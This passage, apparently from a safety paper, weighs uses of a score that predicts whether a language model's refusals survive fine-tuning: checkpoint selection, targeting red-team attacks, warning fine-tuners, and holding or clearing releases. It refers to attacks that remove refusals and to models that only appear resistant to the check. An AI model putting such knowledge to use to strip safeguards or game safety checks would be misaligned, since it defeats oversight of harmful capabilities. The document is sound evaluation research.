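Choosing among checkpoints during training is the easiest use to defend. A developer might have 50 versions of a model that are equally good at ordinary tasks and be able to attack only five. A score that ranked versions somewhat better than chance would help the developer choose which five, and the attacks would expose any that it had badly overrated. The developer wants the best available version and does not have to declare it safe, so the overall share of models that are resistant doesn't matter. But the score would have to distinguish versions from a single training run, which differ only slightly, and FRAG failed to rank similar unlearning methods. The developer should also attack a few versions chosen at random, because repeatedly selecting for a score can favour versions that only look resistant.

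Using the score to choose which models red teams attack for weaknesses is promising when there are many models and only a minority are dangerous. Casper and colleagues point out that platforms host thousands of modified models, too many to attack one by one. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 models lose their refusals after ordinary fine-tuning, and that a score again classifies 90 per cent of each kind correctly. It flags 90 of the 100 fragile models and 90 of the 900 others. Testing those 180 models finds 90 per cent of the fragile ones, whereas random testing would need about 900 tests to find as many. Testers should keep some capacity for unflagged models, because ten fragile ones remain among them. The advantage over random testing disappears if nearly every model is fragile, as seems to be the case under deliberate attack. The score would then have to predict how many steps a model withstands.

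People who fine-tune a model for ordinary purposes could benefit from a warning that their training may damage its refusals. The existing evidence fits this use best, since several earlier tests used harmless examples. An unnecessary warning would lead to an extra safety test, but a hospital that adapts a model should repeat that test anyway, because it takes less work than recovering from an unnoticed failure. A forecast would therefore need to add something more specific, such as which of two datasets is riskier or whether smaller updates would avoid the damage. The hospital should never use a forecast as a reason to skip the test.

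### Holding back or clearing a release

A worrying score gives the developer little new information. In the example, 99.4 per cent of models with a worrying score are fragile, but so are 95 per cent of all the models. Acting on the score is easiest to justify when the model has a dangerous capability that is not available elsewhere and the developer holds the release only while it attacks a copy. A temporary hold can be based on weaker evidence because, unlike publication, it is reversible. If the attack succeeds, the developer can base the decision on that result instead of the score. A longer hold based only on the score would make sense where nobody can run a proper attack, and would require evidence that the score works for models of that size and type.

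Clearing a release is the hardest use of the score to justify. A mistaken release cannot be undone, fragile models are probably much more common than resistant ones, and the developer has an interest in a reassuring result. A developer could rely on the score alone only if it had passed the validation described earlier with a very low rate of false reassurance, even against attackers who know the defence. The case for using the score is strongest when a model has already survived long attacks by several independent teams and lacks the dangerous knowledge because its developer filtered the data. A good score could then support the claim that the attackers had not overlooked an easy route, but the main evidence for release would still be the failed attacks and the missing knowledge.
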